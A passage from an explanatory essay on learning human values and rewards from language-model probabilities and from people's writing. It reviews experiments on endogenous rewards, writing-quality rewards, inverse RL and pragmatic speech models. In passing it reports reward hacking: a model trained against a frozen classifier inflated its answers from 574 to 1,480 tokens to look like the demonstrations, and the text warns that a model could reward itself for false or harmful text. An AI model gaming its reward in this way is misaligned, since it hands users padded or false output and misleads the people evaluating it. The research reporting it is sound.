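Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers in which a reward model must score the better answer higher. They computed the reward from the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Alibaba. The table compares the reward's accuracy (in per cent) with that of a Skywork reward model, the best of the four they list that were trained on preference data, and with that of asking the same Qwen model whether each answer was good.

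| | Endogenous reward | Skywork reward model | Asking the same Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics | 56.7 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Code | 53.2 | 54.5 | 36.8 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| Easy pairs | 86.9 | 89.0 | 70.7 |
| Normal pairs | 74.4 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Hard pairs | 49.4 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Average over difficulty | 70.2 | 70.1 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matched the Skywork model overall, even though it needs no preference data or further training and Skywork needs both. The tie depends on chat, where the endogenous reward is 15 points ahead. It trails Skywork in the other three subjects, and its accuracy on the hard pairs is about chance.

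The choice of model limits what this shows about pure prediction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so its probabilities reflect the answers its developers taught it to give as well as the text people wrote. If it assigns a high probability to a clear and polite answer, that preference may come from Alibaba's post-training. A cleaner test would run the same comparisons on the base model, before post-training.

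The score in the table also differs slightly from the one in the theory. Li and colleagues reasoned that early tokens influence everything after them, so they weighted the reward of token number $h$ by $0.93^{h-1}$, with a minimum weight of 0.03. In a 500-token answer, the first 49 tokens carry about half the total weight. This reduces the penalty on length, but the soft values in the middle of a response cancel only if every token counts equally. With unequal weights, the total still includes those values and the arbitrary constants that the model's predictions don't determine.

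In the two-letter language, halving the weight of the second letter makes the two networks' rewards rank strings differently, even though the networks make identical predictions. The first network's rewards put $ba$ above $aa$ (−0.69 against −0.92), while the second network's put $aa$ above $ba$ (0.08 against −0.69). A real network has particular logits, so its weighted score is well defined and may be useful, but the guarantee doesn't cover that score.

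Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, later tested the same Qwen model on a different kind of comparison. (Li is also the first author of the paper that introduced the endogenous reward.) Their benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles, with prompts that each suit one of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while a request for something to tell teenagers about it at a safety workshop suits a chatty one. The endogenous reward preferred the better-suited answer in 61.3% of pairs. The Skywork model, which it had narrowly beaten on RM-Bench, scored 64.7%, and the Qwen model scored 66.8% when Zhou and Li asked it to judge the answers directly. The network evidently had information about which answer was suitable that the answer's probability didn't reflect.

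The ranking also depends heavily on the instruction the model is given. Li and colleagues used a dataset with separate preferences for academic, business, literary and entertainment settings, and gave the model an instruction describing one of these settings before it scored the answers. With the academic instruction, the reward agreed with the academic preferences in 76.9% of pairs. With the entertainment instruction, it agreed with the entertainment preferences in 72.1% of pairs and with the academic preferences in only 30.4%, far below chance.

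Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, since users could change the judge by changing its instructions. But it complicates value learning. The same network gives opposite verdicts on the same answers depending on the prompt, so it has a reward function for each prompt rather than a single one to recover. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the standard of quality when they wrote the instruction. The result makes sense if the reward measures what a certain kind of writer would probably say.

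### Training a model on its own probabilities

A reward can also serve as a training target. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. The model's average score on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a hard competition, to 10.7 on the Minerva set.

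The model improved even though no one told it which answers were right. Mathematics is a favourable case because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while errors lead to many different ones. A model that reaches the right answer 40% of the time, and no particular wrong answer more than 5% of the time, can improve a lot by giving its most common answer more often. Some of the gain may also have come from staying on the subject. In one example, the original model was asked for the smallest positive $a$ for which $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ has only real roots. The answer is 3, but the model wrote a Python program, made up an output of 0.0 and carried on from there. After training, it gave a short solution to the same problem.

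The method can improve a model this way only once. Li and colleagues prove that if the trained model has fully optimised the reward, extracting a new endogenous reward from it and training again changes nothing. They also warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful text that fits the patterns it has learned.

The endogenous reward suits creative writing less well, because good stories don't have to agree with each other. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that training on this reward pushes a model towards predictable, formulaic and less varied text, which they call triviality bias.

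The proof that it happens is short. Take any unfinished text, and let $\pi_s(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ under the fixed model that supplies the reward. If the model in training picks tokens with probabilities $\pi(v)$, its average reward for the next token is

$$\sum_{v} \pi(v) \log \pi_s(v)$$

This is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest. The best policy therefore always writes the most probable token. After "The color of the sky is", a model that writes "blue", "grey" and "falling" with their original probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 earns −0.44 on average, while one that always writes "blue" earns −0.14.

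The proof leaves out the penalty that developers usually impose for moving away from the starting model. The penalty prevents a complete collapse, but it may not prevent much. If its weight is $\beta$ and the starting model also supplies the reward, the best policy for the next token is

$$\pi(v) \propto \pi_s(v)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of "blue" rises from 0.87 to 0.98. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their mathematics run, which would make the power 101 and leave the other two words with practically no chance. Training pushes the model toward this optimum but can stop well before reaching it.

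### Correcting for predictability

A reward with triviality bias can still improve a model's writing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of DeepWriting, a collection of 20,000 high-quality writing samples, then trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on prompts from the other half. The plain version of the reward was the fine-tuned model's average log-probability per token, which avoids directly penalizing length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged the writing, and the plain reward improved eight of the nine scores. The exception was HelloBench's test of long-form text, which includes continuing a story. Probable text is usually coherent, and apparently the fine-tuned model's writing could still become more coherent.

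The plain reward does less well on individual sentences. Wang and colleagues had three language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 pieces of writing. On average, the plain reward scored these sentences slightly lower than ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08). Wang and colleagues also used the reward to pick as many sentences from each piece as the models had, and this recovered 20.7% of the models' choices.

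Their correction compares the specialist with the generalist, which is the same model before it was fine-tuned on the chosen writing. The reward for a token becomes

$$\log \pi_s(v) + k\,(1 - \pi_s(v))^{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_s(v)}{\pi_b(v)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the generalist and $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive settings. The last factor is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The bracket shrinks the correction to nothing for tokens that the specialist was almost certain to write anyway.

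For example, suppose $k$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and the specialist gives a word a probability of 0.2. If the generalist also gave it 0.2, the reward is the log-probability, −1.61. If the generalist gave it only 0.05, the correction adds 1.11 and the reward rises to −0.50. The reward is higher because the word, though still fairly unlikely, is four times as likely in the chosen kind of writing as in writing generally.

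| | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, long-form text | WritingBench, literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 54.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.1 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| Then trained on the plain reward | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Then trained on the corrected reward | 86.3 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 67.8 |
| Then trained on the correction alone | 76.2 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 60.1 |

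The corrected reward beat the plain one on all nine scores. It also scored the judges' favourite sentences higher on average than the others and found 35.8% of them. The correction mattered less in a separate mathematics experiment with a Qwen model, where the average score was 44.1 after fine-tuning, 48.9 with the plain reward and 50.2 with the corrected one.

The last row of the table shows that training on the correction without the specialist's log-probability left all nine scores worse than they were after fine-tuning alone. A reward for what distinguishes good writing also needs something to keep the text coherent, and rewarding ordinary predictability does this.

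The correction also shows that the information about quality came from the selection of training texts. The ratio of the two models measures what changed when Wang and colleagues trained on DeepWriting, and it favours good writing because somebody chose the texts in that collection. If the collection had contained bad writing, the same formula would have favoured whatever is distinctive about bad writing. The plain reward in this experiment also reflected that selection, because it came from the specialist.

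### The same answer in different words

Even when the text is better selected, a probability still belongs to a particular string of words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how this affects a model's judgments of new answers. They built two kinds of reward model from the same language models. One scores a response by how much training has raised or lowered its log-probability. The other has a reward head, a small extra layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both on the same preferred and rejected answers with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

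In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained reward heads and log-probability rewards to prefer four sentences agreeing with a statement over four disagreeing with it. Both learned this perfectly. When Razin and colleagues reworded the sentences without changing their meaning, the reward heads still got every comparison right, but the log-probability rewards got about 2% right. Learning nothing about agreement would have left the log-probability rewards near 50%, so training had taught them to prefer the reworded disagreement.

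This happens because when training makes one way of agreeing more likely, some of that probability comes from other words that could have stood in the same place, and these are often other ways of agreeing. A reward head's scores don't have this constraint. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations, so their scores move together. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes a related difficulty with the token-level decision process, in which even a slight rewording leads to states that a reward model has probably never seen.

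The results on larger datasets are more mixed. This table gives the average accuracy of six language models, in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Log-probability reward | Reward head |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.2 | 97.1 |
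| Mathematics | Mathematics in different wording | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

Log-probability rewards are clearly worse when the wording changes, but as good or better when the subject changes. They have a 10-point advantage on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues don't fully explain, so calling these rewards poor in general would be too strong.

Razin and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the weakness arises because a model that scores answers by their probability must also be able to write good ones, which is often harder than recognising them. They trained such a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It was right about 99.3% of new pairs, although it could not write a single correct route.

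These models learned from preference pairs, so the figures don't directly measure how a pure predictor would do. But a pure predictor may well have the same weakness. The weakness remained when the comparison with the starting model was dropped, leaving only the plain log-probability. A pure predictor also has to divide the probability of an idea among all the ways of phrasing it, as in the slogan example.

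### Learning from chosen demonstrations

Researchers can learn a reward by comparing good text with worse text, instead of reading it off a finished predictor. A Google DeepMind team tried this in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They fine-tuned language models on summaries, translations and solutions to arithmetic problems. Some runs used ordinary next-token training, and others used an inverse reinforcement learning method that penalizes large token rewards and mixes some of the model's own attempts into the training data. The team then checked whether responses with higher task scores also had higher total rewards.

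For ordinary next-token training, the correlations were practically zero, between −0.05 and 0.04. For the IRL method, they were 0.17 for arithmetic, 0.43 for translation and between 0.41 and 0.65 for summaries. The low figures may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They compared responses across different prompts, but the total endogenous reward includes a soft value that varies by prompt and cancels only when the responses compared share a prompt. Still, they found that they needed the model's own attempts to get consistent correlations. A collection of good summaries doesn't show what makes them better than bad ones. The attempts supply something like the missing option set, the responses that a writer could have produced but the expert didn't.

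*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) makes the comparison easier to inspect with PARED, a method that reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, Gemma 3 27B, and the rest describe the response's topics and length. A simple classifier learns to use these numbers to distinguish demonstrations from responses by the model being trained. The reward is the classifier's log-probability that a response is a demonstration. The researchers keep refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses as the model improves.

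GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. The researchers list the lack of human demonstrations as a limitation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the trained model's responses with the original's. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

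| Further training | From the original model | From the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| On the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Imitating the demonstrations won 79.0% of comparisons, and adding the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. This is good evidence that demonstrations can hold usable information that imitation misses. A baseline reached 82.0% from the same starting point by training on pairs in which the demonstration was preferred to the model's earlier response.

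Refitting the classifier was essential in this setup. With the classifier frozen, the model learned to write longer responses because the classifier associated length with demonstrations. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. By then the classifier usually rated the model's responses as more like demonstrations than the actual demonstrations. With refitting, responses stayed near 650 tokens.

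Telling demonstrations from a model's responses is also a different skill from telling good responses from bad ones. In a separate test, Wiliński and colleagues used the classifier to choose the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier rated a demonstration higher than a response from that model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Yet the response it chose beat a random one of the 16 only 58.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the 16 responses were too similar to leave much room for improvement.

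The researchers supplied some of PARED's information about values. They judged that GPT-5.1's responses deserved imitation, and they decided to score helpfulness and harmlessness. The classifier cannot determine which of its two sets of text is better. If the researchers had labelled rushed forum answers as demonstrations, it would have learned to reward their features.

The win rates give a rough idea of how much those scores contributed. When training started from the original model, using the scores directly did as well as PARED, so the demonstrations added nothing measurable. When it started from the fine-tuned model, PARED did 12 points better, which suggests that it learned something about how GPT-5.1 balanced the features. But the order reversed when Gemma 3 4B replaced the Qwen model: direct training on the scores won 75.9% of its comparisons, and PARED won 61.8%.

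The choice of features also made a large difference. When Wiliński and colleagues dropped length and trained the original Qwen model with the other seven features, PARED's win rate rose from 72.1% to 84.6%, with the same demonstrations and procedure.

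## Is written text evidence of what its writers value?

The experiments with DeepWriting and with GPT-5.1's demonstrations began with text that somebody had already judged worth imitating. Nobody has made that judgment about most of the text a base model learns from, so any information about values in it has to come from its writers. Writers can plausibly be treated as choosers, because they pick their words, sometimes with great care, and usually want something when they write. But choice data must also include the options, and it's hard to say what a writer was choosing among.

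### What does a writer choose?

Writers don't choose token by token, though the token is the obvious candidate for the unit of choice because the token-level decision process already treats each one as an action. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, including fragments of words and computer code, and nobody who has typed "The soup wasn't" considers them all. Often only one continuation makes sense. After the first half of "restaurant", for example, the second half is highly probable because of spelling.

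Other tokens reflect a choice the writer made before writing, or no choice at all. If she honestly reports "This morning I made myself a cup of tea", she has to write "tea" because that is what she made. She may have chosen tea over coffee that morning, or she may have wanted coffee and found the jar empty.

Blondel and colleagues' correspondence implies that a writer who chose among whole sentences would produce the same statistics as one who chose token by token with suitable scores. A model's success at predicting tokens therefore doesn't show that writers choose token by token.

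Sentences are more promising. A restaurant reviewer might hesitate between "The soup wasn't bad", "The soup was fine" and leaving the soup out. She has few options, and she may care which one she picks. But her preference depends on the purpose of the review, which could be to warn people off or to help a friend's business. That purpose belongs to the whole review, and there are too many reviews she could have written to list.

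She also chose to write a review at all. That choice had only two options, like the choice of whether to switch off a robot, but only one of them leaves any text. Suppose a café has 1,000 customers, of whom 900 are mildly pleased and 100 are furious. If 2% of the pleased customers and 30% of the furious ones post a review, the café gets 18 good reviews and 30 bad ones. A learner that ignored the decision to write would infer that most customers hated the café.

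These decisions are nested, so no single unit is the right one to study. A writer's options are easiest to study in sentences, and most of the experiments concern messages of about that length. But anyone who studies sentences still has to assume a set of alternatives the writer could have chosen.

### When the assumed options are wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. She misses a cheaper, duller packet on the same shelf that holds more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

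To measure the damage from such mistakes, they simulated a person who demonstrates the best route she can think of across a grid with lava. A simulated robot inferred her reward function from the route twice, once assuming her real option set and once assuming a wrong one, and then planned its own routes. Regret is the reward, measured by her true reward function, that the robot lost by assuming the wrong option set.

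| Options the robot assumed | Did the person's real options include the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong option set often did no harm. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases the person had only terrible routes and took the least terrible one. The robot compared her route with better ones that she didn't have. Hers was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she liked lava.

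Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set of options. For text, the set of all possible strings certainly includes whatever the writer considered, so using it rules out the severe errors in the last row. It doesn't rule out the case in the fourth row, where the best option never occurred to the person. This is common for writers, who often think of the right words the next day. In another of the paper's simulations, one extra option was enough to produce a regret of 0.666. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. These are toy worlds, mostly with random option sets, so the sizes of the errors mean little for text, but the mechanism carries over.

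### "It wasn't bad"

The rational speech act model is a detailed account of how people choose among sentences. It starts with an imaginary literal listener who knows only what words conventionally mean. The speaker scores each possible utterance by its effect on this listener and picks one using the Boltzmann choice model. A real listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer, from what the speaker said, what would have made her likely to say it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. This is literally true even if she ate them all, but "all" would then have been more precise, so Bob concludes that she left a few.

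Precision isn't all that speakers want. In Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, the score of an utterance $u$ from a speaker with opinion $s$ is

$$U(u; s) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}[V \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P(\phi \mid u) - C(u)$$

The first term is high if the listener would guess her real opinion. The second is the average of $V$, how much the listener would like an opinion to be true, over the opinions he might infer. The third is high if she comes across as having a particular balance $\phi$ of honesty and kindness. $C(u)$ is a penalty for length, and the $\omega$s are the weights she puts on the three goals.

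Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say about Bob's poem. They told each participant how many hearts out of three Ann thought the poem deserved, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose "It was" or "It wasn't", and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann thought the poem deserved no hearts and wanted to be both informative and kind, participants favoured "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad". The full model explained 97% of the variance in their choices, compared with 83% for a model in which Ann cares only about being informative. The fitted weight on Bob's feelings was 0.31 when Ann was trying to be kind and 0.02 when she was trying to be informative.

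So one opinion can come out in different words. The reverse is the problem for value learning, because one set of words can come from different opinions. *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes a simpler formula with a weight $\gamma$ on being informative and $1-\gamma$ on pleasing the listener, which is enough to show this. With a charge for length added, it is

$$U(u; s) = \gamma \ln P(s \mid u) + (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}[V \mid u] - C(u)$$

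Suppose Ann is equally likely to think the poem is bad, fair or good, and these opinions are worth 0, 1 and 2 points to Bob. She can say one of three things. The table gives the probabilities that a literal listener would assign to her opinions after hearing each statement.

| What Ann says | Bad | Fair | Good | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "It wasn't bad" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
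| "It was good" | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1.78 |

Suppose the negation lowers an utterance's utility by 0.1 and the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 3. A blunt Ann, with $\gamma = 0.9$, almost always calls a bad poem bad. A kind Ann, with $\gamma = 0.2$, calls a bad poem good 60% of the time and "not bad" 29% of the time. If Ann says "It wasn't bad", what she probably thinks of the poem depends on whether she is blunt or kind.

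| Assumption about Ann | She thinks it's bad | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.3% | 95% | 4% |
| Kind | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Blunt or kind, with equal chances | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| Blunt, and never says "It was good" | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

"It wasn't bad" is faint praise from a kind speaker, because she would probably have called a good poem good. The last row is a case of choice set misspecification. In some families "not bad" is the highest praise anyone gives. If Ann's family is like this, an observer who assumes she could have said "It was good" will put the chance that she liked the poem at 4% when it should be 50%.

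A review on a website doesn't come with a record of how much weight its writer gave each goal or what else she could have written. Yoon and colleagues could fit the weights because they had specified Ann's opinion and goals themselves. They point out that real speakers have a potentially infinite set of utterances to choose from, and that cultures may weigh these goals differently. If we used weights fitted to Americans on a crowdsourcing site, we could badly misread a reviewer in Osaka.

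Some polite wording is also just habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* reports an experiment with an artificial language in which the form that worked best wasn't always the one people had heard most. Speakers favoured the form that worked, but still drifted towards recent usage. An observer who assumes a phrase is popular only because of what its users want will overestimate how much they want it.

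### Learning rewards from what people say

Researchers have nevertheless recovered rewards from language under favourable conditions. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking game in which one player had preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. This player saw three flights and described the one she wanted to a second player, who had to learn to pick flights for her. The researchers collected 2,568 messages, including "anything but american" and "one stop that is short".

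Their idea was that the wording reveals more than the flight does. If a customer picks a flight that is both expensive and operated by JetBlue, she might like either feature. If she asks for "the JetBlue flight", the airline is probably what matters to her. Their model of the speaker therefore mixes two motives:

$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

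Here $\theta$ represents her preferences. $P_{\text{action}}$ describes a speaker who wants to get the right flight this time, and $P_{\text{reward}}$ describes one who wants to convey her general tastes. Lin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and tested how often the model could use the inferred preferences to pick her best flight from three new ones. It was right 52.8% of the time using only the flights that the messages referred to, 57.8% using only the wording, and 59.1% using both, compared with 33% for guessing. The 59.1% result is about as good as knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the others.

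The model also needed an option set, for which Lin and colleagues used short messages from other players, excluding any with digits. This is a reasonable stand-in when everyone is booking a flight from the same kind of list of options, but it's hard to think of an equivalent for the web.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, inferred people's preferences from free-form messages. In their game, one player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without seeing what they were worth. A teacher who could see their values sent chat messages after each round. The researchers' model estimated how positive each message was and what it was about, then updated its estimate of the teacher's preferences. "Keep it up excellent" raised the estimated value of whatever the learner had just collected, and "I think Yellow is bad"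 lowered the estimated value of yellow things.

The researchers first collected messages from 104 pairs of people, then had 148 new people teach three artificial learners. The literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a small neural network earned 35.0%. A version with two assumptions about conversation earned 42.8%. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and gradually discounted features the teacher hadn't mentioned. Human learners earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores.

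This method has no option set. It interprets a message without comparing it to others the teacher might have written, except that the discounting treats silence about a feature as mildly informative. It succeeded because teachers were describing their preferences to someone who needed to know them.

In a 2022 experiment, Sumers and colleagues studied a case in which the learner must work out what kind of help it is getting. Ninety-nine people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms and sent 2,772 messages from drop-down menus. A guide could tell a tourist which mushroom to take or describe the value of a feature, such as that spotted mushrooms were good. Guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit more.

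A listener who doesn't know how many patches ahead the guide is thinking can assume a number or infer it along with the rewards. On future patches, a literal listener earned 0.79 on average. Two listeners that assumed a fixed number earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the number earned 0.94. That was slightly more than the 0.93 earned by a listener that knew the true number, evidently because real guides didn't follow the theory exactly. Guides also departed from the theory by regularly choosing a true description over an exaggeration that would have led the tourist to better mushrooms.

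In all three experiments, the speaker was addressing the learner and wanted it to succeed. The researchers had assigned her preferences, so they could check the learner's answer. The writer of an old forum post was talking to other people about something else, and no one has a record of her true preferences to check an answer against.

### Villains, quotations and news

Much of what people write doesn't state what they want or believe. Philosophers distinguish using a sentence, as when someone asserts it, from mentioning it, as when someone quotes it. Writers often mention values without asserting them. Historians quote slave owners, students in debating societies argue for the side they are assigned, and satirists praise what they despise.

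According to the speech act model, a novelist who has her villain say that mercy is for fools chose the line for its effect on readers, perhaps to make them hate him, rather than to recommend cruelty. The line is therefore evidence about her values, but only for an observer who can infer the intended effect from the words. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the grounding function maps the words to that effect. Given a villain's order to burn a village, their grounding function for instructions would return all the ways of burning it, and the learner would infer that the novelist prefers them to the alternatives.

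Factual reports have a similar problem. How often an event appears in text depends on whether people find it worth writing about. People write more about murders than about quiet evenings, but this isn't evidence that they like murder.

Human readers can usually tell what a writer asserts from what the writer only quotes or depicts, because quotation marks, genre and the narrator's tone show who is speaking and how seriously. The endogenous reward doesn't make this distinction, even though most of the information needed is in the text. It gives unlikely text a low score, so a villain's kind word scores badly after three hundred pages of cruelty.

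### What people can only tell you

Unlike ordinary choices, text also includes people's statements of what they value. The woman in the kitchen could write that she only slightly prefers tea, which we couldn't establish by watching her for a hundred mornings. She could also write about choices she has never faced, such as where she would like her grandchildren to live.

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. The paper treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). Such problems can arise even when both want the same thing. For example, if one player picks a number and both get paid if the other guesses it, they will usually fail even though their interests match perfectly. Conversely, in a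 standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent do what she wants. LaCroix concludes that the underlying problem is missing information. On this view, complicated wants require a medium that can convey complicated information, and language is uniquely good at this because people can recombine its parts into indefinitely many specific messages.

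LaCroix thinks watching people's behaviour is a poor substitute for asking them what they value, partly because behaviour is only a proxy for values and partly because asking is much faster than waiting for people to show their preferences.

LaCroix's claim that language is necessary for aligning values is hard to defend. The result about contracts depends on an idealised model, as LaCroix acknowledges, and a principal can't always enforce a contract on an agent more capable than she is. LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, has experimental support. In the flight game, using the wording alone worked better than using the flights alone, by five percentage points.

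Even the weaker claim is about communication between a person who wants something and the agent meant to provide it. A training corpus consists of text that other people wrote for other readers. The learner can't ask the writers what they meant, and their values may have changed since, which is one reason LaCroix thinks pre-training is inadequate. LaCroix also doubts that language models understand language at all, but allows that functional understanding might solve some of these problems. The agents of 2026 have a good deal of functional understanding, since they carry out long written instructions.

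A learner has to interpret what people say about their values, because how often they state a value is a bad guide to how much they care about it. People state values that are in dispute or that distinguish them from their neighbours, so almost nobody writes that they want to go on breathing, though almost everyone wants to.

### Two kinds of writer

Interpreting a statement also requires some idea of who made it, but a next-token loss pools text from all writers. For example, if one group of letter writers adds "God willing" 90% of the time when they mention a plan, and an equally large group adds it 10% of the time, the best prediction for a letter from an unknown writer is a 50% chance of the phrase.

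The Boltzmann choice model, with a temperature of 1, can be used to recover a reward from these probabilities. The reward for adding the phrase, relative to leaving it out, is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, for the first group and −2.2 for the second. The reward recovered from the prediction is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero. That describes a writer who doesn't care whether she writes "God willing", although everyone in the population does care.

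The recovered reward of zero equals the average of the two groups' rewards only because of the percentages chosen for this example. If the second group used the phrase 40% of the time, the prediction would be 65% and the recovered reward would be 0.62, while the average of the two groups' rewards would be 0.90.

The result is stranger when the letters are longer. Suppose every letter mentions two plans, and each writer decides separately for each plan whether to add the phrase.

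| | Phrase both times | First time only | Second time only | Neither time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second group | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Ideal predictor | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The reward recovered from the predictor is higher for both kinds of consistent letter than for both kinds of mixed letter, by log(0.41/0.09), or about 1.5. This difference arises because one author makes both decisions in each letter, so the decisions resemble each other. The recovered reward therefore looks like a preference for consistency, which no writer has.

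The natural repair is a hidden variable for the writer. In place of one reward function for all text, the model has one for each group $g$, and the probability of a text becomes

$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_g P(g)\, P(\text{text} \mid r_g)$$

where $r_g$ is the group's reward function. With two groups, this model can recover the rewards of 2.2 and −2.2, and the false taste for consistency disappears. The mushroom experiment gives some reason to expect that inferring a hidden fact about a speaker works better than assuming one. The same repair would help with Ann, whose bluntness or kindness is another hidden variable.

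The repair needs more than one observation of each writer. If every letter mentioned only one plan, two opposed groups would be indistinguishable from a crowd of coin-tossers. They can be told apart if each letter mentions two plans. In the two-group case, a writer who has used the phrase once probably belongs to the first group, so the chance that she uses it again is 82%, whereas for the coin-tossers it stays at 50%. An ideal next-token predictor for the two groups also gives 82% at that point. Its predictions therefore contain information about the writer that is lost when someone infers a single reward function from them.

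A hidden variable fitted to text will tend to identify voices rather than the people who wrote the text. If a novelist writes as a torturer in one chapter and as a country vicar in the next, the model may assign her to two groups whose values she doesn't share. The model also doesn't establish how strong one group's preferences are compared with another's, or how much weight each group should get.

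$P(g)$ is a group's share of the text, which can differ greatly from its share of the population. If 90 people write one page each and 10 people write 30 pages each, those 10 people supply 77% of the pages. A researcher who knew who wrote what could correct for this by giving each writer equal weight. But that wouldn't account for people with no text in the data, such as people who can't read or write, small children, speakers of languages that are rarely written down, and people whose letters were never published. The café's 882 contented customers who never posted a review are also missing from the data.

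## Can values be told apart from mistakes and beliefs?

Suppose a researcher knew who had written every page and what else each writer might have written. To infer the writers' values, she would still have to decide which of their choices were mistakes, because people fail at things they want and act on false beliefs. For example, Griffiths (2019) writes in *Humans* that we have failed to discover a cure for cancer because our minds are limited, not because we aren't interested.

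The Boltzmann choice model allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random and assumes that worse ones are rarer. Real mistakes are often systematic. There is a proof that behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes, however much of it we observe.

### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what she wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her skill, bias and confusion. Her policy $\pi$ is what she does in every situation, and a planner and reward function fit her if

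$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only the policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces $\pi$.

Take the woman who makes tea when she could have made coffee, and suppose she does so every morning.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful robot would make |
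|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Tea |
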